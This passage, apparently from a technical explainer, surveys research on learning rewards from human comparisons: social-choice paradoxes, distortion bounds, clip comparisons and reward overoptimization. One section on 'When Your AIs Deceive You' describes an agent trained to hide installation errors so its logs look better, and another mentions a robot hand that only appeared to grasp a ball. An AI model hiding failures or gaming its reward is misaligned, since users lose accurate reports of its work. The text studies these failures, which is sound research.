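In the example, the best fit scores B about 0.31 above A. It matches every answer's total but gets every pair wrong:

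| Pair | Actual | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. It shows that the result holds however often each answer appears, as long as the two answers in a pair are drawn independently from the same pool. In the example, B comes first whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the pool, however the rest is split between A and B.

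C helps B because the minority place it between B and A, which widens B's lead among them. The majority place C below both, so it doesn't change A's lead among them. Developers could just as easily make A win, by 2.2 to 1.8, by adding an answer D that the majority place between A and B and the minority place last. The earlier finding that pairs always favour the majority's type of answer applied to people who cared about only two types.

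Labelers can exploit the rule too. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and A would win.

B could reasonably win, since nobody ranks it last, while two-fifths of labelers rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers, which critics see as a bias towards blandness. One can argue for either answer, but how often a language model happened to write C has no bearing on which should win.

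The theorem also assumes that each answer can receive any score. Real reward models calculate all scores from shared parameters, which can make the ranking worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Luise Ge and others showing that a model whose score is a weighted sum of features can rank A below B even if every labeler prefers A. This can happen because the weights that best fit the other comparisons may get this one wrong.

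### What win rates leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. For the minority who need the money, the information matters enormously. Including it gives higher average utility, but users prefer the answer without it in most comparisons, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

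Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options by average utility from pairwise comparisons pooled across people, even with unlimited data. The learned ranking does match the average-utility ranking in some cases, for example when people's departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same bell curve for every option.

They also ran a simulation in which the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility equals the number. From 0.8 upwards, half the people get twice the number and the other half get nothing. Average utility therefore equals the number throughout, and the best option is 1. But the learned scores closely followed Borda count, which ranks option 1 level with option 0.45. A planner who maximized the learned score would choose an option just below 0.8, where Borda count is highest.

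The hidden difference can also be in the instructions labelers receive. In one of Anthropic's data sets, some labelers chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this data and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25% for the model trained on both.

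The paper's alternative learns a range of possible scores for each answer, and can then rank answers by the low end of that range. In the better of two versions, this cut the 25% to 13%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer fell only from 68% to 66%. It works here because answers on which the two kinds of labeler disagree get a wide range. But ranking this way could also penalize information like the Pell Grant advice, which some people value highly and others don't want.

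### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often give the same answer in several wordings. Suppose a pool contains three wordings of A, two of B and one of C, and labelers don't care about the wording. C makes up a sixth of the pool, so A comes first in the learned ranking. Adding a second wording of C raises its share to two-sevenths, and B comes first instead.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call near-duplicate answers "approximate clones". They want a method that barely changes the existing scores when a clone is added, and that gives the clone about the same score as the original. They prove that the standard fit doesn't have this property.

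One repair gives less weight to answers that have close neighbours. It represents each answer as a point in a space and weights it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. Suppose the space is a square and three answers sit at its corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a clone of the third answer is added at (0.9, 1), the third answer and its clone have a combined weight of 0.42, and the first two answers' weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24. Weighting each comparison by the product of its two answers' weights then keeps the fit stable when clones are added.

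Procaccia and colleagues tested this on the single request "Describe Paris". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of labeler, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance scored highest on average, but after clones (near-copies of existing descriptions) were added, those about art did. With the weighted fit, adding clones made little difference.

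The test shows that clones can change the winner, but not how often they do. Procaccia and colleagues point out that real descriptions of Paris would probably not divide so neatly by topic. Their proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair, but in practice most answers appear in only one comparison.

Halpern and colleagues discuss a further limit, which is that someone has to decide which answers count as close. In the example with A, B and C, the repair gives C a weight equal to the share of the space nearest to it. If that share is above a fifth, B comes first, and otherwise A does. The repair stops accidental duplicates from changing the ranking, but the winner still depends on how closeness is defined, which can't be determined from the comparisons.

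### Pairs that nobody compared

The choice of pairs also determines which preferences the model has to infer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 1% of the time, the odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99. Their product is 1, so the model predicts that A beats C half the time. If A instead beats B 99.9% of the time, the odds for that pair are 999 to 1, and the prediction for A against C rises to 91%.

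In 1,000 comparisons of A and B, the difference between A winning 99% and 99.9% of the time is nine labels, which careless clicks alone could account for. Moderate preferences are much safer to chain. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, raising the first figure by one percentage point changes the predicted rate at which A beats C by only about half a point.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, proved that this sensitivity has no upper limit as preferences approach 0% or 100%. They imagine two reward models trained on the same data, in which A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 2% of the time. One model learns that A beats B 99.99% of the time, and the other learns 98.01%. The two models look almost the same on the training data, but by the paper's formula, the first predicts that A beats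 C 99.5% of the time (the paper prints 96%) and the second predicts 50%.

Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each data set, the first animal was preferred to the second 99% of the time, and the first and third were never compared. The rate at which the second was preferred to the third varied across data sets from 0% to 100%. The trained model's preference between the first and third sometimes swung from near 0% to near 100% after a fairly small change in the data. Some of these swings did not occur where the formula predicts them. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that this reflects the model's existing biases and difficulties in training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that preferences between options not compared in the training data are unstable than that the formula explains why.

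Xu and Kankanhalli prove that models of rankings of three or more options are less sensitive, but such rankings cost more to collect. When a particular pair matters, it is simpler to compare that pair directly.

### How far below the best average

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility people can lose when a model learns only from comparisons. It defines "distortion" as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the trained model delivers. A distortion of 2 means people could get only half the achievable average utility.

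The analysis assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with utility gaps multiplied by a number β. If people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 99% of the time, β is about 4.6. At that value, if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34, however many people take part.

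Suppose 19% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from every other answer. The other 81% get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from every other. The minority nearly always choose the special answer, while the majority reject it only 61% of the time because they hardly care. Comparisons between the special answer and any other therefore come out 50–50, as do comparisons between any two of the others. No one can tell from the data which answer is special, even though its average utility is 0.19 and that of the others is 0.08.

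A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the 2.34. It looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat in a majority vote, like the maximal lottery in the previous section, and does so without scoring answers. With A, B and C, it always gives A.

RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues showed that, without a KL limit, its distortion is at most about 5.5 when β is 4.6. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered this bound to about 4.7 for pools in which every answer is equally common.

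With a KL limit, RLHF can do far worse if the compared answers differ from those that the reference policy writes. Suppose people have these utilities:

| Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Answer A has an average utility of 0.21 and answer B has 0.04, and about 70% of people would choose A over B. But B beats answer C slightly more often than A does, 4.9% of the time versus 4.6%. If C makes up 99% of the compared answers, these results decide the ranking, and B scores higher than A.

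This does no harm if the trained model can give C, which scores highest. But suppose the reference policy writes A and B about equally often and almost never writes C. A KL limit of 0.69 then lets the trained model switch entirely to A or entirely to B, but it can make C only slightly more likely. RLHF chooses B, which gives people about a fifth of the average utility that A would. This is a different problem from an optimizer reaching answers that nobody compared, because people compared all three.

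Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and that it can be unbounded if the two answers in a pair are not picked independently. They warn that this could matter for Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that fits the same formula to users' choices, because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

The worst cases that Gölz and colleagues describe may be rare in ordinary RLHF. Most of the answers that InstructGPT's labelers compared came from the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the distribution of compared answers exactly matches that policy.

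The guarantee for Nash learning holds however developers choose the pairs, but it covers only the average over everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that it doesn't protect particular groups of users, and asks whether a method could extend the guarantee to many overlapping groups at once. Asking each person for more comparisons could also help. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain assumptions about people's utilities, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each one is. Developers could then maximize average utility directly.

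### Does RLHF find the majority's favourite?

In the opening example, RLHF fails to choose A even though a majority prefers A to each of the other answers. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reply in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF does choose such an answer when the labeling is realistic. Because labels are expensive, they assume that exactly one labeler compares each pair of answers to a prompt, so every pair is recorded as a 100% to 0% preference. If one answer wins all its comparisons, it has the highest possible Borda count, so the reward model ranks it first.

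The proof is sound, but it concerns the winner in the recorded labels, which may not be the answer that most people prefer. Suppose a different, randomly chosen labeler judges each pair among A, B and C:

- A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time.
- B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time.
- The labels form a cycle 24% of the time, and all three answers get the same score.

B therefore wins more of the recorded comparisons than A. If one labeler ranks all three answers, as InstructGPT's labelers did, A comes first 60% of the time. But a reward model learns from many prompts at once. If answers like A, B and C appear under thousands of prompts and the model scores each type similarly across them, it fits the overall win rates and again ranks B's type first.

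Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's success under their assumption "largely incidental", because it depends on developers collecting only one label per pair. They recommend that developers who do collect several labels per pair replace them with the majority's choice before fitting. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first, and adding copies of C doesn't change that.

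Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already take majority votes in this way. Voting makes the winner depend less on the pool, but it discards the size of each majority. Alipour and Goyal give the same limit on distortion for the Copeland rule as for Borda count. A majority vote would also still leave out the advice about Pell Grants.

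## Comparing short clips and partly seen behaviour

Labelers can read a chatbot's whole answer, but a robot or software agent makes hundreds of choices in a row, and people usually compare short clips of its behaviour or see only some of what it did. From these comparisons, the planner has to work out a reward for each step so that an agent maximizing total reward does what people want.

In the most favourable case, people compare complete trajectories, meaning everything the agent does from the start of a task to its end. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assume that people eventually compare every pair of trajectories the agent could produce, and that they choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with a trajectory's total reward as its score. Later rewards usually count for less in that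 total, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

Under these assumptions, the comparisons determine the best policy in that environment. As with single answers, the rate at which people choose one trajectory over another determines the gap between their totals, and these gaps determine every total up to a shared constant. A policy's value is the average total of the trajectories it produces, so adding the same constant to every total doesn't change which policy is best.

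### Why the result needs people to make mistakes

The guarantee fails if people never err. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent choosing between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing. If the loss is worth −10, the agent should gamble when the win is worth 11, for an average of 0.5, but play safe when the win is worth 9, for an average of −0.5. In both cases, someone who never errs prefers the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss, so no number of their comparisons would show which policy is best.

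How often people err shows how large the gaps in reward are. If ten units of reward make one point of score, people choose the win over the safe option 75% of the time when the win is worth 11 and 71% when it is worth 9. If one unit makes one point, they mistakenly choose the safe option about once in 60,000 comparisons when the win is worth 11 and once in 8,100 when it is worth 9. A planner with a few thousand comparisons could hardly tell these people from someone who never errs.

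The result therefore relies on people making mistakes at exactly the rate the model assumes, as Skalse and colleagues point out. Asking people to compare the gamble itself with the safe option would avoid this reliance. Comparisons between lotteries over trajectories determine the best policy even if people make no mistakes, for the same reason that comparisons between lotteries determined the value of the bicycle relative to the mug and the car.

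### What complete trajectories leave open

Comparisons of complete trajectories don't determine the reward for each step. With γ = 0.9, a learned reward could add 4.5 whenever a household robot enters the kitchen, subtract 0.5 for each further step it stays there, and subtract 5 when it leaves. If the robot always starts outside the kitchen, these amounts cancel out over every complete trajectory, so no comparison could reveal them. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such adjustments, called potential shaping, never change the best policy, even in a different environment. But they can change it if the discount factor changes. With γ = 0.5, entering the kitchen and staying there would be worth an extra 4 points, so the robot might go there unnecessarily.

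The comparisons also do not determine the reward for anything the agent could not do while people were judging it. Suppose the cellar door was locked throughout. Any reward for entering the cellar would fit the data. This does no harm while the door stays locked, but once someone unlocks it, the robot might rush into the cellar or refuse to go there when asked, depending on how its reward model happened to extrapolate. Economists face the same gap when their data omit part of the range of goods.

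Demonstrations reveal even less about the reward than comparisons do. If an action has two equally likely results, watching a skilled agent take it reveals at most their average value. Rewards of 10 and −10 for the two results fit the behaviour as well as −10 and 10, because both average to zero. If the odds change to 90% and 10%, the action is worth 8 under the first reward and −8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for this kind of data, small changes in how the environment works can leave the value of the affected actions completely undetermined. Comparisons of trajectories avoid this problem because people see each result separately.

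### Adding a constant to every step

Clips introduce a more serious ambiguity. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and the goal is 10 steps away. The task ends when the agent reaches the goal, or after 100 steps otherwise. For simplicity, later rewards count in full. Now add 2 to the reward for every step, so that the agent gains 1 point per step instead.

People compare two five-step clips, and in one of them the agent also picks up a coin worth 3. The original totals are −2 and −5, and the new ones are 8 and 5. The gap is 3 either way, so both rewards predict that people choose the clip with the coin 95% of the time. The same is true of every pair of five-step clips in which the task is still running, because the change adds 10 to both totals. But the two rewards disagree about complete runs:

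| What the agent does | Total at −1 per step | Total at +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in 10 steps | −10 | 10 |
| Reaches the goal in 50 steps | −50 | 50 |
| Never reaches the goal | −100 | 100 |

An agent that maximizes the first reward goes straight to the goal, while one that maximizes the second avoids the goal until time runs out, and would avoid it forever without a time limit.

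Adding 50 to the score of every answer to a prompt was harmless because a chatbot gives one answer and receives the constant once. Here the agent receives the constant at every step, so it can change its total by making the run longer or shorter. The problem disappears if every run lasts the same number of steps. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be partly why researchers so often use tasks of fixed length.

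Comparing clips of different lengths would also help resolve the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons among clips of every length determine the reward for every possible step exactly, which comparisons of complete trajectories do not. The comparisons among clips include a single step against no step, which shows whether the step is worth taking. The ambiguity therefore comes from using clips of equal length rather than from using short ones.

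Knox and colleagues ran into the problem in experiments with a delivery game. When they fitted a summed reward to their first set of human comparisons, the resulting agent did worse than one that moved at random. They had to collect more comparisons in which one clip ended early because the agent had finished.

One-step clips also contain no information about the discount factor γ, since they have no later rewards to discount, so the developers have to supply it themselves. Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 3 points in five steps. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth about 1.8 and the agent should wait, but with γ = 0.7, it is worth about 0.5 and the agent should take the 1 point now.

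### Judging clips by regret

People may not judge clips by summed reward in the first place. Knox and colleagues propose that they judge by regret, meaning how much the agent's choices in the clip cost it compared with the best it could have done. In a task without chance events,

regret = best total available from the start of the clip − (reward during the clip + best total available from its end)

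Suppose again that each step has a reward of −1 and the agent starts 10 steps from the goal, so the best possible total is −10. In one two-step clip, the agent moves towards the goal and ends 8 steps from it, so its regret is 0. In another, it moves away and ends 12 steps from the goal, so its regret is 4. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50–50 split. If people judge by regret, they choose the first clip 98% of the time.

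Unlimited comparisons based on regret determine the best policies for any clip length, whether or not people make errors. A clip has zero regret exactly when every choice in it was a best choice, so the top-ranked clips together show all the best choices. Two reward functions that lead to the same comparisons must therefore have the same best choices. Under regret, adding 2 to the reward at every step would change the comparisons, because reaching the goal early would become a mistake and people would reject clips that showed it.

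The proof assumes that people can recognise the best choices. This is reasonable for a van on a small map, but it comes close to assuming that people already know the policy the planner is looking for. Judging by regret can also conflict with judging by results. If the win in the earlier gamble is worth 11, someone who judges by regret prefers a clip of the agent gambling and losing 10 over a clip of it playing safe. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

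The study tested which model describes people better by teaching participants the rules and payoffs of the delivery game and asking them to compare clips. The final data contained 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, against 0.69 for guessing, so regret fits better, though neither model predicts individual choices closely. Regret also produced a nearly optimal agent more often when the training sets were small, but both models always produced one with the largest sets, which included the additional clips that ended early.

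### Teaching people to judge as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried instead to make people fit the model. They used the same delivery game and randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a group they steered towards summed reward or regret.

| Method | People per group | Judged more by summed reward? | Judged more by regret? |
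|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant figure for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, comparing clips from another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear change |

The first method is only a proof of concept, because the researchers need to know the true reward to calculate the figures. For the last method, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". In a version of the game with random teleportation, the rewording had no significant effect in the intended direction.

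Most of the interventions led to better learned rewards, but training people in the same game to judge by summed reward led to worse ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identification problems of summed reward. People who faithfully follow that rule ignore whether a clip leaves the agent in a good position, and this information may have helped the learning in the control group. Making people fit a model more closely therefore doesn't help if the model omits information needed for planning.

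The experiments were small, and the researchers excluded many people who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. They removed 33 of 60 participants from the experiment on wording. In the first training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 from both the control group and the summed-reward group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. Regret training may have failed to carry over to the second game because it was tiring, as participants' reports suggest, or because the control group already judged largely by regret.

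Participants also didn't always agree with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained in the first game to use summed reward rated it 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for regret. Some of their comparisons may therefore show how well they applied the rule rather than which behaviour they would want from the agent.

### Rewarding what looks good

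A person can follow the assumed model perfectly and still mislead the planner if they see only part of the agent's behaviour. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study people who see only observations, such as a log file, and score each log by the average total reward of the behaviours they believe could have produced it. Standard RLHF treats these as scores for the behaviour itself, so it learns how good the behaviour looks and trains the agent to maximize that.

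For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

Lang and colleagues use this to prove a theorem about cases where the same behaviour always produces the same observations. Suppose the learned policy has the highest apparent value but is not the best policy, and the best policy has a lower apparent value. Compared with the best policy, the learned one must then make people overestimate it more, or give up true value while making people underestimate it less, or both. The paper calls the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. At least one must occur because the learned policy has a lower true value but a higher apparent one, so either the overestimation is larger or the underestimation is smaller.

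In one example, an agent has installed the drivers for a graphics chip, which is worth 1 point to the user. It can then try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on the chip. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages, and hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point. Suppose the installation works half the time.

If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the user can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation (a total of 1) or hid a failure (a total of −5). A user who thinks these are equally likely scores the log at −2.

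| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

In this example, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, because a visible failure scores −4 but a hidden one looks like −2. Leaving errors visible would score higher only if the user put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6. The agent needs no intention to deceive, since hiding errors scores higher.

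A suspicious user can cause a different failure, called overjustification. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers. If the user is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, stopping looks to them like −4.4. Attempting the installation with errors visible is worth only −2.5, but it looks better to the user than stopping. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that no errors are hidden.

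A user who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would estimate its average value correctly, so the learned value would match the true one. Otherwise, the developers could try to model what the user believes, but Lang and colleagues show that this recovers the right values only sometimes. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. If the user thinks the two cases equally likely, the developers can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the user's choices. The true value is 11 in both cases, but values of 21 with suppression and 1 without it would fit those choices equally well. If installation succeeds half the time, these alternative values make suppressing errors worth 8 on average and showing them worth −1.5. Developers who knew exactly what the user believes could therefore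 still train the agent to hide its failures.

In simulations of this example and a similar one, modelling the user's beliefs led to the best policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF failed. According to the theory, the data in one of those three cases were still ambiguous, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

### Choosing when many rewards fit

Most methods return one of the rewards that fit the data and treat it as the true one, much as Afriat's construction returned one utility function out of many. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward that fits. For each possible decision, the planner calculates the largest loss it could suffer under any of these rewards, then chooses the decision for which that loss is smallest.

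The paper illustrates this with a simulated person, Alice, who values three kinds of object on a road. The task is to estimate how much more she values one way of driving than another. The true difference is 0.39, but after six pieces of feedback, any value from −0.62 to 1.02 is still possible. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't establish which way of driving Alice prefers, and the midpoint could have had the wrong sign. The paper's algorithm only estimates the difference between two given policies and doesn't search for the best one.

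Caution of this kind can also produce odd decisions. Suppose a planner knows only that each step in the earlier task is worth either −1 or +1. Going straight to the goal is optimal if steps are worth −1, but forgoes 90 points if they are worth +1. Never reaching the goal has the same worst-case loss. The robust choice is to arrive at step 55, which falls 45 points short of the best possible score under either reward.

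Lazzati and Metelli recommend calculating the worst-case loss as well as the decision, because a large loss means that the feedback is inadequate for the task. In this case, one more kind of comparison would be enough, such as between a run that reaches the goal in 10 steps and one that is still going after 50. People would almost always choose the first if each step subtracts 1 point, and the second if each step adds 1 point.

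## Learned rewards under growing optimization pressure

Lazzati and Metelli recommend keeping every reward that fits the data, but developers usually train a single reward model. The harder they optimize against it, the further the language model's answers move from those that people judged. In experiments that measure the effect on quality, quality typically rises at first and then levels off or falls while the learned score keeps climbing. Researchers call this overoptimization. The learned score is the proxy reward, and the better standard they use to judge the result is the gold reward.

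### A reward model in place of people

Measuring quality at many levels of optimization would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of human labelers. Their gold reward was the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. In 100,000 pairs of answers, they always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized language models against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

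One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that best-of-n sampling picked with a small proxy:

| Number of samples | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Scores for a single question jump about like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the initial one. Gao and colleagues found that the average gain in gold reward was close to

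- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

α and β depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly that improvement later reverses.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d. The gain peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β and falls to zero at d = α/β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per question. It returns to zero at a divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion samples. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gradually.

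Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is good evidence for its shape. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it must be wrong for very small changes.

Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimization across the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

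### Larger proxies and more comparisons

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a weaker reversal. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell as they grew. The language model being optimized was no more prone to overoptimization when it was larger. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the same proxy than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

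More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training once on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues could not find as neat a formula for the effect of data as for that of model size.

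The timing of the comparisons also matters. Developers could stop at k evenly spaced points during reinforcement learning, collect new comparisons of the current model's answers, and retrain the proxy. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up, the formula gives an extra gain of βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this gain but did not test it, and the formula for it must fail when the steps become very small.

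### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

A proxy can overstate an improvement without making answers worse. Suppose each proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold scores and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 2 points above average in gold reward, and the other 2 points are noise. A higher proxy score still always means a higher expected gold score, so this kind of noise can't explain a decline in gold reward.

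Gao and colleagues think that the decline comes mainly from extrapolation, for example when a proxy keeps rewarding extra length past the point where length helps. If so, noise lowers α and poor extrapolation produces β. This fits the finding that larger proxies, which probably extrapolate better, have a smaller β, but the experiments did not separate the effects of noise from those of poor extrapolation.

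### What a gold model can stand for

A gold model gives consistent labels at almost no cost, so researchers can measure exactly how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labeled its training data. These experiments show that overoptimization occurs even when the labels contain no mistakes. Because the gold model has a utility function by construction, its preferences cannot form a cycle, change with the options offered, or differ between labelers. The experiments therefore don't measure the additional problems that real people's preferences cause.

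But the gold model is itself a reward model, fitted to comparisons of ordinary answers. When an optimizer moves far from such answers, the gold score becomes an extrapolation too. In the riddle, the gold model scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", though most people probably wouldn't. Gao and colleagues also warn that the errors of different reward models may be substantially correlated. If the proxy and the gold model both give confident nonsense too high a score, the gold score keeps rising where human approval would fall. The gold score's peak is therefore a poor guide to where human approval would peak.

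Experiments with a gold model also cannot detect a mismatch between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues treat this mismatch as a separate source of overoptimization that their experiments do not cover, and cite a robot hand that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods have no separate proxy to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, its variant IPO, and SLiC. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the data set, and the models' win rate served as the gold reward.

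Models that moved moderately far from their starting point won most often. When the settings allowed more divergence, models often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a parabola in KL divergence. But a parabola in d, which Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so these results support a rise and then a fall in win rate but don't establish which formula describes it.

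Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to identification. These methods reward a model for raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, but do not directly constrain the probabilities of answers outside the data. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain only two comparisons, both between the first and second, with one win each. If the reference policy writes those two equally often, a model fits perfectly whether it gives each of them half the time or gives each of them 1% of the time and the third answer 98% of the time.

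In a toy problem with a single recorded preference, all three methods shifted substantial probability from the compared sequences to sequences outside the data. Among language models of the same size, those that more accurately predicted people's choices in the comparisons did not write better summaries.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took up the question that Gao and colleagues had left open, which is how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. They proved that, in a simplified model,

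gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain is the average gold reward of the trained model's answers minus that of the reference policy's. The other symbols are:

- σ, the standard deviation of gold reward across answers
- K, the limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy
- M, the number of comparisons
- p, the chance that any given answer is a candidate for the prompt at hand

In the model, the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from one normal distribution. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the answers is suitable. The researchers choose which pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the future prompt, and the reference policy picks answers without regard to reward. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way, so the ceiling applies to every training method.

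The proof derives one limit from K and another from M. The limit from K uses the standard inequality that, for any quantity f and any two distributions P and Q, the average of f under P is at most KL(P ‖ Q) + log(the average of e^f under Q).

1. Let P describe the trained policy's choices and Q the reference policy's. Let f be t times the chosen answer's reward above the mean, where t is any positive number.
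2. Under Q, the choice has nothing to do with reward, so the chosen answer's reward is an ordinary draw from the bell curve. The logarithm in the inequality is then at most t²σ²/2.
3. The divergence is at most K, so t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. This holds for every t. The tightest version has t = √(2K)/σ, and gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

M limits how much the policy can gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Since rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is still the mean. The policy can therefore gain no more than it would by always picking the best suitable answer in the data, if that answer is better than average.

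On average, at most 2pM answers are both suitable and in the data. Let Z be the amount by which the highest reward among them exceeds the mean, or zero if none exceeds it. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × (reward − mean)) over these answers, so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of Z is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This has the same form as step 3, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t completes the proof.

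If every answer suits every prompt (p = 1), the ceilings are:

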